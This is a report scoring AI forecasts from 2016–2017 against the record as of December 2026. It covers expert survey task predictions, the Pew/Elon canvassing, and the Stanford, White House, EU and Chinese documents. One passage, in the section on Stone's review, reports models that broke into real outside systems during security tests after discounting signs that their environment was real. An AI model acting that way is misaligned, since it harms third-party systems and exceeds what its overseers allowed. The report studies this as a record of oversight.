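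Asking about jobs made a much bigger difference. Some respondents considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) before estimating when machines would be able to do every occupation. They put that 122 years away, 77 years later than the date given for every task. The two answers nearly contradict each other, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job. The median chances at twenty years were 10 per cent for all tasks and 0.01 per cent for all jobs. Respondents considered their own job, AI researcher, the hardest of the four to automate, and the median respondent gave it no chance within ten years and a 1 per cent chance within twenty.

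*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap in a later survey and suggested two possible reasons for it. People may think of occupations as including physical work, or they may end up imagining employers actually replacing staff. The predicted dates also depend on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates switching from averages to medians as having a high impact on the result, but reports very low confidence that it would be an improvement. Anyone who quoted "2061" to a parliament in 2017 was quoting one of several dates the same people would have given.

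### The first scoring, in 2023

The survey contained 32 shorter-term forecasts, which are easier to test, on tasks from folding laundry to proving theorems. Levermore, then at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked them in February 2023. The survey had defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to try. Outsiders can't observe that, so Levermore looked for tasks that some public system had already done. To allow a year for the work, Levermore compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey with what had been done after six and a half.

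He judged that ten tasks had been met and 22 had not, and thought the true number met was between 7 and 15. The researchers' answers implied about nine, and their Brier score was 0.21. To test whether they had been too cautious or too bold, he then moved every date and scored the answers again.

| Dates used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
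| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

(Levermore's summary gives 0.26 for dates 1.5 times later. The table uses the 0.27 from the body of his article, where he lists all the variants together.)

The researchers had the overall pace about right, and the poor score of the shuffled dates suggests that they also knew something about the order. But 0.21 is a modest achievement, because someone who knew in 2016 only that ten of the 32 tasks would be done could have matched it by answering "31 per cent" every time. The score is also sensitive to single rulings. If a task with a 10 per cent forecast changes from unmet to met, the score rises by 0.025, so one or two disputed rulings could erase the advantage over the shifted dates.

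### The tasks ten years on

By mid-2026, many more of the predictions had reached their dates. Researchers who gave years had predicted at least an even chance of success within ten years for 28 of the 32 tasks. The exceptions were translating a newly discovered language, proving publishable theorems, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and writing a bestseller. Researchers who gave probabilities had included one for exactly ten years ahead.

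The verdicts for December 2026 below are new judgements, except that Levermore's ten successes are kept. "Met" means that a public system has done the task or something plainly harder. "Unclear" means that the evidence comes close, but the verdict depends on how the task's wording is read. "Not shown" means that no well-known public demonstration exists. It does not mean that the task is impossible, and a little-noticed success could overturn the verdict. Results from the second half of 2026 count because the survey allowed a laboratory up to a year to do the work.

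| Task | Even chance after (years) | Chance given for 2026 | Levermore, 2023 | December 2026 | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual text | 20 | 20% | Not met | Unclear | Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate a rare language from a grammar book, a different test |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 10 | 30% | Not met | Unclear | OpenAI's Whisper learned from captioned audio, but not under these limits |
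| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 7 | 50% | Not met | Met | Ordinary chatbots do it in the major languages |
| Staff a telephone bank | 6 | 40% | Not met | Unclear | An Australian bank reversed 45 job cuts linked to a voice bot in 2025 |
| Group unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | 50% | Met | Met | Unchanged |
| Recognise an object after one picture | 8 | 25% | Not met | Met | General models compare new photographs with a single example |
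| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 10 | 50% | Met | Met | Unchanged |
| Transcribe speech | 10 | 65% | Met | Met | Unchanged |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 | 50% | Not met | Unclear | Cloned voices fool ordinary listeners; the task requires experts |
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | 5% | Not met | Met | The results of autumn 2026, discussed below |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 5% | Not met | Met | DeepSeek's and Axiom's results of 2025, discussed below |
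| Win at Go with a human's amount of practice | 8.5 | 10% | Not met | Not shown | No known system wins after about 50,000 games |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from screen video | 5 | 70% | Not met | Unclear | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 without using screen video |
| Play any new game like a novice within ten minutes | 10 | 25% | Not met | Not shown | Success on particular games is not enough |
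| Win at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 90% | Not met | Not shown | No major laboratory is known to have made a serious attempt |
| Beat professional testers at Atari games | 10 | 50% | Not met | Met | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 standard games in 2020 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 5 | 40% | Not met | Not shown | The usual test of fast learning allows two hours |
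| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 5.5 | 55% | Not met | Not shown | Robots fold clothes, but no known one matches a worker's speed |
| Outrun the best humans over 5 km | 10 | 30% | Not met | Met | A humanoid robot's half-marathon in April 2026 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 57.5% | Not met | Not shown | Robots have joined bricks into small models only |
| Learn to sort long lists | 5 | 50% | Met | Met | Unchanged, though the wording is open to dispute |
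| Write simple Python programs | 10 | 50% | Met | Met | Unchanged |
| Answer factual questions | 5 | 50% | Met | Met | Unchanged |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | 50% | Met | Met | Unchanged |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 10 | 40% | Met | Met | Unchanged |
| Write a high-scoring school essay | 7 | 25% | Not met | Met | Ordinary chatbots do it |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 10 | 27.5% | Not met | Unclear | An AI-made song led a Billboard country sales chart in 2025, a much easier one |
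| Imitate a particular singer | 10 | 60% | Not met | Unclear | Most listeners cannot pick out AI songs; the task requires experts |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 1% | Not met | Not shown | No AI-written novel is known to have made the list |
| Explain its moves in a game | 10 | 30% | Met | Met | Unchanged |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Met | Met | Unchanged |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | 20% | Not met | Unclear | Models recover simple laws and struggle with complicated ones |

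That makes 17 tasks met, eight unclear and seven not shown. The ten-year probabilities add up to 12.9, so respondents who gave probabilities expected about 13 successes, and there were at least 17. Respondents who gave dates came closer to the total. They expected about 18, if we round their answers down to the nearest stated probability, as Levermore did.

The Brier scores are worse than in 2023. On the 24 settled tasks, the ten-year probabilities score 0.34 and the dates 0.32, both worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 per cent. Even if every unclear task were settled in the researchers' favour, both scores would be 0.28. Two of the firm verdicts are also disputable. A strict reader might not count the theorem task as feasible, and a generous one might count Angry Birds as feasible because hardly anyone has tried it. If both verdicts also changed in the researchers' favour, the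 ten-year probabilities could score as low as 0.23.

Giving every settled task a 10 per cent chance would have scored 0.58, far worse than the researchers, while giving every task a 90 per cent chance would have scored 0.24 and beaten them. The researchers scored poorly because of their low forecasts. They gave eleven settled tasks less than a 50 per cent chance, with an average of 21 per cent, and seven of those happened.

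They also expected progress in the wrong places.

| Kind of task | Number | Successes expected by 2026 | Met | Unclear | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, speech and images | 9 | 3.8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Mathematics, code and physics | 5 | 1.3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Answers, essays, songs and stories | 8 | 2.8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Games | 7 | 3.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Robots | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Levermore had already noticed in 2023 that progress was faster than forecast in text and code but slower in games and robotics. The timing of the survey may explain part of this. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the first replies, when the field was becoming known for its work on games. Laboratories then moved their money to language models. A forecast about Angry Birds therefore depended partly on whether anyone would still be interested in the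 game, although respondents had been told to ignore that.

Learning an unfamiliar game quickly does seem hard for machines, though. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed predictions for the year, including one that gave AI roughly an 80 per cent chance of playing a game like Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026. The 2016 task was harder because it covered any randomly chosen game and allowed less than ten minutes of play.

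### Mathematics and the physical world

The Putnam is an annual mathematics exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and the median mark is often close to zero out of 120. The researchers who gave dates put a 50% chance on a machine matching the best entrants within 35 years, by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. Those problems had been public for a year, so the model might have seen solutions. That was much less of a concern in the December 2025 contest, where a system from the company Axiom Math produced computer-checked proofs for all twelve problems, some of them after the time limit for human entrants. Machines therefore reached this level in about nine and a half years, roughly a quarter of the expected time.

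The theorem task had the most distant forecast of all 32, with even odds only after 50 years. It asks for a system that can "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and think of the theorems as well. Proofs of that difficulty are now possible with AI. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximation, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, October 2026).

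Autonomy is harder to establish. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the way, and people had posed both problems long before. But in another post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (November 2026) discussed a new algorithm for connecting a network at the lowest cost. Its three human authors credited the main ideas entirely to AI and said their own part was checking, simplifying and clarifying. Aaronson added that using AI in this way had become standard. The survey question was only whether a leading laboratory could build such a system within a year, and after these results it would be unreasonable to answer no. A reader who requires the machine to choose its own theorems, without anyone directing it, could still mark the task as unclear.

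Predictions about robots had more mixed results. The researchers who gave dates expected robots to fold laundry within five and a half years and assemble LEGO within ten, and robots still do neither at the required standard. Robots have done better at running. In April 2026 a humanoid robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that average pace it would cover five kilometres in about 12 minutes, faster than the men's road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. In 2016 the researchers probably did not expect a robot to outrun every human before one could fold shirts as fast as a shop worker.

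### How later surveys moved the dates

Researchers answered similar questions in three more surveys by the end of 2023. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the first in late 2019 and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). That survey's definition was easier to meet, requiring machines to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

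| Survey | Answers to the question on all tasks | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 (easier definition) | 289 | 2060 | Not comparable |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 2116 |

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose replies they could match, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change could be due to chance in so small a group. Researchers now expected AI to manage the narrower tasks sooner. Calculated with the method used in 2019, the date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that new language models might be the reason.

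The headline date then hardly changed until 2023, when it fell by 13 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since the previous survey, and many researchers seem to have revised their views in response to these products, later than the public did. The 2022 answers support this. In *Through a glass darkly*, Alexander (2023) was impressed by the 2016 forecasts but found the 2022 ones unreliable, because respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. A researcher who specialises in one branch of AI may know little about recent progress in another.

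AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was much the largest survey, with 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15 per cent. Participants received $50 each. On average, the predicted dates for the 32 original tasks moved one year earlier, but the researchers were again far too cautious about mathematics. They gave AI even odds of producing publishable theorems within 22 years, by 2045. In answer to a new question, they predicted that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved three years after the survey, though with human guidance.

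In both 2016 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 48 per cent in 2016 to about 70 per cent in 2023. But the 2016 questionnaire did not include a question about whether governments would regulate AI, so the researchers' record on capabilities is not direct evidence of their judgement on oversight.

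### The Pew and Elon canvassing

We have to rely on a less rigorous source for views on oversight from the same summer. Between 1 July and 12 August 2016, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina invited nearly 8,000 technology experts and interested members of the public to answer questions about the future of the internet. Pew Research Center's *Code-Dependent* covers a question on algorithms that 1,302 of them answered. Elon University's *The 2016 Survey* (2017) presents the same material under the title "Algorithm impacts by 2026", which gives many otherwise undated remarks a deadline.

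The organisers called it a canvassing because they had not drawn a random sample. They invited people who had made good predictions before or whom journalists often quoted, and encouraged them to pass the link on. About 80 per cent of respondents lived in North America, and more than half chose to stay anonymous. Only 2 per cent said their main interest was as a legislator, politician or lawyer, a small share for a group that would discuss regulation.

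The main question was whether the overall effect of algorithms on individuals and society would be positive or negative. Of the respondents, 38 per cent expected more good than harm, 37 per cent more harm than good, and 25 per cent an even balance. These predictions are too vague to score because no event could settle them. Nearly all respondents expected algorithms to spread further, and they did, but this was the safest prediction available and was already a premise of the question as worded.

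The useful material is in the written comments, which 728 people supplied. Many demanded oversight. Justin Reich of MIT wanted new forms of code review that would respect trade secrets without letting companies use them to avoid scrutiny. One anonymous respondent proposed that companies should have to publish all their training data, test software for its values before release, and keep people in control of lethal systems. Maria Pranzo, who worked for a design charity, imagined a branch of the Federal Communications Commission staffed by coders. These are proposals rather than predictions, and their number is a poor measure of how strongly people felt, because the question had prompted them to say "what kind of oversight mechanisms might be used".

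Many of the same people doubted that oversight would work. Some thought companies and governments would prevent it. Dariusz Jemielniak, a Polish professor of management, wrote that governmental and international governance was "virtually powerless" against the harmful effects of algorithms. John Sniadowski, a systems architect, expected international companies to find ways around national controls. Others blamed the technology. An anonymous scholar predicted that the gap between what algorithms could do and what regulators understood would keep growing as machine learning advanced. Pew Research Center published no count of optimists and pessimists about oversight, so it is unclear which view was more common.

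### Named predictions about oversight

A few respondents made predictions specific enough to check. Pew's editors selected these from hundreds of comments, so they are a poor sample of what respondents thought. The verdicts on their accuracy are new to this report.

| Respondent | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Whitaker, consulting executive | A backlash, then more transparency and more trust | Partly came true |
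| Mark Lemley, law professor | Government will need to prevent some uses of data or compensate for discrimination | Partly came true, if it counts as a forecast |
| Lauren Wagner | OpenAI and similar organisations are emerging as oversight bodies | Did not come true |
| Stephen Downes, Canadian researcher | Automation will make much government regulation unnecessary | Did not come true |
| Dariusz Jemielniak | Governments and international bodies will be nearly powerless | Partly came true |
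| Anonymous | A weak oversight group, if any | Too vague to score |

Whitaker gave the most detailed forecast. He expected a "substantial near- to mid-term backlash", in which organisations would have to defend their algorithms and some would face reputational damage or legal consequences. The backlash would lead to more work on transparency and bias, and eventually to greater trust. The first half of this forecast was very accurate. In 2020 the British government abandoned exam grades set by an algorithm after students protested. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority, partly through a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US claim that its hiring software rejected older applicants. Research on bias also grew into a field with its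 own conferences.

The trusting future that Whitaker predicted hasn't arrived. In Pew's own polls, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up from 37 per cent in 2021. The record on transparency is mixed. European law now requires more disclosure, but the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic assessment of what AI companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Whitaker set no date, so a defender could say that the world is still in the backlash.

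Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, wrote that "the government will need to step in", which is part forecast and part recommendation. As a forecast, it held up well on prevention in Europe, where the law now bans some uses of personal data, and less well on compensation. It held up badly for the US federal government, which Lemley most likely had in mind.

Wagner's comment has held up worst. She described OpenAI, which its founders had set up as a non-profit seven months earlier, as an example of the "oversight bodies" emerging to assess the impact of algorithms, and noted that it had no need to generate a financial return. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 and became one of the companies that others wanted to oversee. In 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation in which the original non-profit holds about a quarter of the shares. Wagner was right that organisations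 would appear to assess AI systems from outside, but she was wrong to treat a young organisation's account of its own purpose as evidence of how it would behave once it needed money.

Downes, of Canada's National Research Council, reasoned that much of government consists of monitoring and regulation, and that automated factories, vehicles and sensors would make this work unnecessary. Automation did spread, but AI regulation grew with it. Downes had overlooked how much the machines themselves would be regulated.

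Jemielniak's pessimism was closer to the truth, at least outside Europe and China. No international body can yet stop an AI company from doing anything. But the European Union and the Chinese internet regulator are not "virtually powerless", because their rules bind companies. Most of the canvassing's pessimists wrote about "government" without saying which one, and the 80 per cent of respondents based in North America presumably meant the US government.

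## What expert panels and governments said they expected

Most people in these surveys had no power to make their predictions come true. Four documents from the same period came from institutions with more influence, and they mixed predictions with advice and plans. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study panel, which reported in September 2016, could only advise. The White House directed the agencies it wrote about in October 2016, but President Obama then had 100 days left in office. The European Parliament passed a resolution on robots in February 2017, but the European Commission normally proposes EU laws. China's State Council, which issued a national AI plan in July 2017, runs the country's government.

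| Document | Predicted | Proposed | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford panel | US law is unlikely to treat AI comprehensively in the near term | More AI expertise at all levels of government | A new panel every five years |
| White House | Human-level general AI is very unlikely within 20 years | Adapting existing rules before writing new ones | A follow-up report on jobs by the end of 2016 |
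| European Parliament | Existing liability rules will not be enough for robots that make their own decisions | An EU agency, a register of robots and a liability law | Nothing it could carry out alone |
| Chinese State Council | AI may disrupt employment, legal theory and privacy | Self-discipline by AI companies | AI rules, ethical norms and safety assessment, with dates |

Peter Stone, the computer scientist who chaired the Stanford panel, reviewed its projections in 2025. All the other verdicts below are new judgements.

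### Cars and robots first

All four groups thought of AI largely in terms of machines that move, such as cars, drones and robots. The Stanford panel called transport a prime example of rapid adoption. The White House's only detailed case study of regulation covered self-driving cars and drones, and the Chinese planners told officials to speed up safety laws for self-driving vehicles and service robots. The European Parliament's definition of a "smart robot" required "at least a minor physical support", which excluded chatbots.

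This guess was reasonable in 2016, when a driver had just died in a crash with his car on autopilot and chatbots were mostly a nuisance. But China's first binding AI rules covered recommendation feeds, fake videos and chatbots, and EU negotiators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's draft law.

The Stanford panel expected AI to advance "gradually—not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", which would make it easier for people to adapt. It added that small improvements in techniques, computing power or data could occasionally lead to "game-changing applications". That fairly describes ChatGPT, which combined methods several years old with much more data and computing power. The forecast partly came true, though the prediction about easier adaptation held up less well.

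Another of the panel's expectations has held up poorly. The panel wrote that as machines improved, people would probably concentrate on what machines could not do as well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". Ten years later, machines prove famous theorems, but no known robot folds laundry as fast as a shop worker.

The panel's most quoted line is that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". No such race has appeared in the decade since, although it was easy to predict that film-style robots would not arrive. Their continued absence, however long, could not confirm the panel's further claim that such a race is probably impossible.

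### The chairman marks his own panel

In early 2025, Stone quoted that line in *Artificial Intelligence* without its last four words, "or probably even possible", and wrote that he still stood by it (Stone, 2025). He gave no reason for the cut, which leaves only the easier of the two claims. He then went through the panel's subjects one at a time.

| Subject | Stone's assessment |
|---|---|
| Transport | Slower: much of what the panel projected for 2030 now looks reasonable for 2040 |
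| Home robots | Slower: only robot vacuum cleaners have really succeeded |
| Health care | Relatively slow in clinics, with great promise in drug discovery |
| Low-resource communities | Relatively little progress, which did not surprise him |
| Entertainment | Happening as projected, and in sport at least as fast |
| Jobs | Broadly accurate: AI has changed many jobs and eliminated few, if any |
| Not foreseen | The need to teach everyone about AI, research into how generative models represent information, and new jobs such as prompt engineer |

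The panel's boldest forecast was that self-driving vehicles would transform the typical North American city within fifteen years, as traffic jams and parking problems "become obsolete". In February 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, but robotaxis have not ended traffic jams anywhere. Stone was right to stop defending the date, although the forecast isn't due until 2030.

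The panel did better on home robots than Stone's table entry suggests. In 2016 it warned that technical limits and the cost of reliable machinery would confine robots to narrow uses for the foreseeable future. It was more optimistic about self-driving cars, perhaps because they were already in the news.

Stone graded the 2016 panel generously in places. The biggest change of the decade for oversight was that one model could do thousands of different jobs, whereas the panel had described a field in which every application took years of its own research. Stone listed the study of generative models among the things nobody had anticipated, but he did not count the models themselves as something the panel had missed.

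He also wrote that there had been progress on all three of the panel's policy recommendations, and the record since is less encouraging:

- The panel wanted governments to acquire technical expertise. The Biden administration hired more than 200 AI specialists, but many of them left or lost their jobs in 2025.
- It wanted to remove legal obstacles to outside research on AI systems. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main US anti-hacking law, one of the two laws the panel had named. In October 2024 the US government refused an exemption from the other, a copyright law, for researchers who test AI systems for bias.
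- It wanted more money for research on AI's social effects. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major public funder, cancelled more than a thousand research grants, including many on misinformation.

Stone could not have known about most of these reversals, which came after his article. The reversals show how easily a new administration can undo this kind of progress.

Stone's confidence about danger is harder to test. He saw little risk that AI models would soon escape control and threaten human existence, at least compared with nuclear weapons and pandemics. Nothing of that kind has happened, but there have been small failures of control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation,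 but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. These break-ins were far from an existential threat, but a reader of Stone's article would not have expected them within two years. Stone was more worried about human misuse, and doubted whether anyone could make the safeguards against it reliable.

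He was also sure that current models did not "come close" to fully replicating human intelligence. The most recent landmark he could cite was a surprisingly strong performance on school olympiad problems in 2024. Less than two years after his article, a mathematician and an AI model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. His judgement now looks wrong for mathematics but still sound for most physical work. He had predicted this pattern, writing that machines would master games and online tasks more readily than real-world tasks.

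### What the White House thought it would see coming

The National Science and Technology Council report made a longer-range forecast than Stanford's panel did, saying that general AI was "very unlikely" within twenty years. That was hard to reconcile with a survey the report itself cited, by Müller and Bostrom, in which the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 41 per cent by 2036, which few people would call very unlikely.

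The officials knew how weak such forecasts were. In a footnote they cited a review of fifty years of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. They therefore suggested watching for milestones. Researchers at the White House workshops had named three kinds of sign that general AI might be approaching:

1. A single system handles broad, loosely defined work, such as cleaning a house as well as a person does.
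2. A single method replaces several that researchers had used for different applications.
3. A system applies what it learned in one task to others. The report's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then uses that knowledge to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

By 2023, with thirteen of the twenty years left, chatbots had passed the third test and arguably the second. No robot has passed the housecleaning version of the first. The milestones were a better guide than the date because they gave officials a reason to change their minds.

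On the same pages, the officials wrote that if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive, monitoring might become harder and public concern might grow. This forecast came true. In March 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or how it had trained the model, citing competition as one of its reasons. Companies' transparency scores have since fallen and Americans have grown more worried about AI, though secrecy is surely only a small part of why people worry.

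### Relying on the agencies that already existed

The two American documents agreed on regulation. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence counted at least sixteen federal agencies that governed sectors related to AI, and it opposed a single regime for all those sectors. It forecast that US law would not treat AI comprehensively in the near term, which has held true for ten years. It called public pressure for tougher rules "probably inevitable" in its overview and "inevitable" in its policy chapter.

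In the web edition of that chapter (*Section III*), Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) wrote that "new or retooled laws and policies will be needed", but warned against adding regulation for its own sake. They based their argument on a comparison of privacy rules in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, detailed rules had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, vaguer goals combined with strict transparency and real enforcement had led companies to hire privacy staff and take privacy seriously. Deirdre Mulligan, one of the two scholars who made the comparison, sat on the committee that oversaw the Stanford study.

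This implies that detailed AI rules will produce paperwork, while broad duties with publicity will produce safer conduct. The EU's high-risk rules resemble the first kind and California's law on frontier models resembles the second, so comparing their effects could eventually test this forecast. It is too early to do so because California's law is less than a year old and the EU's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

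The White House wanted agencies to check first whether their existing rules covered a risk, and to adapt those rules if necessary. It expected them to hire senior technical experts for this work. The approach has worked fairly well for cars, even without a federal law on self-driving. White House officials had complained that nobody consistently collected data on car incidents short of fatal crashes. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The agency also used its ordinary recall powers. After it investigated Tesla, the company recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add safeguards to its Autopilot software.

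The Stanford panel predicted that product liability would probably matter more as people became less responsible for what machines did. In line with this, a Miami jury in August 2025 found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had been using Autopilot, and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

Some advice took much longer to adopt. The White House recommended that federal agencies take extra care to check AI systems that help make important decisions about people. The president's budget office turned a version of this into binding instructions in March 2024, more than seven years later. The Trump administration replaced those instructions in April 2025 but kept testing and monitoring requirements for "high-impact" uses.

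The sector-by-sector approach did not cover general-purpose models, because no agency regulated them. A car regulator can examine the software in a car, but a chatbot that people use for medical advice and investment tips is still not a drug or a share-trading system. To find out what the most powerful models could do, the federal government had to use a 1950 defence law in 2023 and create new voluntary reviews in 2026.

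The White House argued that concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because the right near-term policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said that work on existing security, privacy and safety problems would build the skills needed for later ones. This was plausible in 2016, when no laboratory had a system worth inspecting for dangerous general abilities, but it is much less plausible now. Reporting large training runs to the government and testing models before release take time and money, and their value depends heavily on how dangerous the models might be. A defender could reply that the reviews of 2026 responded to present security concerns, which is how the White House said policy should develop.

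### A liability law and "electronic persons" in Europe

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) consists mostly of requests, so it contains few predictions to score. Its most precise forecast, that more than 20 per cent of Europeans would be 65 or older by 2025, came true but was about population ageing rather than robots. It also repeats a Commission forecast that Europe "might" lack "up to" 825,000 computing professionals by 2020, wording that any smaller shortfall would also fit.

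Parliament's main prediction about law in the resolution was that traditional rules "will not suffice" where a robot can make autonomous decisions, because they would not identify who should pay for the damage. It therefore asked for a law on the legal questions likely to arise over the next ten to fifteen years, and wanted the Commission to choose between two approaches. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under what Parliament called risk management, whoever was best placed to reduce the risk pays, even if they were not negligent.

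The resolution passed comfortably. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The Commission did not have to act on the resolution, but had to give reasons if it refused. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reported an early answer that EU laws on machinery, product safety and other matters already applied to robots.

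| Request in 2017 | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An EU agency for robotics and AI | The Commission opened an AI Office within its own departments in 2024 | Partly met |
| A register of advanced robots | The AI Act creates a database of high-risk AI systems, sorted by use | Partly met, and not yet in force |
| A law on liability | New product liability rules in 2024; the Commission withdrew a separate AI directive in 2025 | Partly met |
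| Study of compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | Studied, but no general EU scheme for robots | Study done, no scheme |
| Study of "electronic personality" | Expert advisers and later Parliament itself rejected it | Study done, idea dropped |
| A "black box" recorder in advanced robots | The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs | Partly met, and not yet in force |
| Study of compulsory tracking for drones | Many drones have had to broadcast their identity since January 2024 | Met |

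In October 2020 Parliament repeated its request for a liability law, this time asking for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI. The Commission responded in September 2022 with two proposals. One updated the EU's 1985 product liability directive, under which manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. The new version treats software, including AI, as a product. It became law in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into effect.

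The other proposal, the AI liability directive, covered cases where a victim must show that somebody was at fault. Someone who lost a job offer to a biased hiring system, for example, would struggle to prove what had gone wrong inside it. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. This was weaker than the strict liability Parliament had wanted. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

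The conditional forecast therefore partly came true. EU lawmakers decided that the 1985 rules were inadequate for software and AI, but they extended those rules instead of creating a new kind of liability for autonomous machines. National fault rules still cover the cases that the withdrawn directive would have made easier to prove.

The resolution became famous for "electronic persons", the last of six options that Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider". Under this option, the most sophisticated robots might, in the long run, have a legal status that made them responsible for repairing damage they caused, much as a company can owe money in its own name. Parliament also said that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. Many people misremember the resolution as a prediction, or even a decision, that robots would have rights.

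More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personality for robots in 2018. One objection was that it would let manufacturers escape responsibility, since a robot has no money except what its owner gives it. An expert group advising the Commission said in 2019 that legal personality was unnecessary, and Parliament agreed in its 2020 resolution. A 2017 prediction that Parliament's requests would lead to nothing would have been right about electronic personality but mostly wrong about the others.

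### China's dated targets

China's plan was the only one of the four documents to set deadlines for regulation. The wording here is from the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*.

| Due | Target | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "initially establishing AI ethical norms, policies, and regulations in some areas" | Governance principles in 2019; rules on testing driverless cars from 2018 and labelling AI-made video from January 2020 | Came true |
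| 2025 | "initial establishment of AI laws and regulations" | A privacy statute that covers automated decisions, in force since 2021; four sets of binding AI rules | Came true |
| 2025 | Ethical norms and policy systems | A national code in 2021; compulsory ethics review of sensitive research from December 2023 | Came true |
| 2025 | AI security assessment capabilities | Compulsory assessment of public chatbots since 2023 | Came true |
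| 2025 | AI security control capabilities | No agreed way to tell | Too vague to score |
| 2030 | "more comprehensive AI laws and regulations" | No general AI law so far | Not yet due |

The security assessments involve substantive testing. Under a technical document from February 2024, companies must test a chatbot with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. They must also use separate sets of questions that the chatbot should and should not refuse, so that a company cannot pass by making a model refuse everything. Much of the testing concerns political and illegal content, so it is weak evidence that China can control an AI system that behaves dangerously in other ways.

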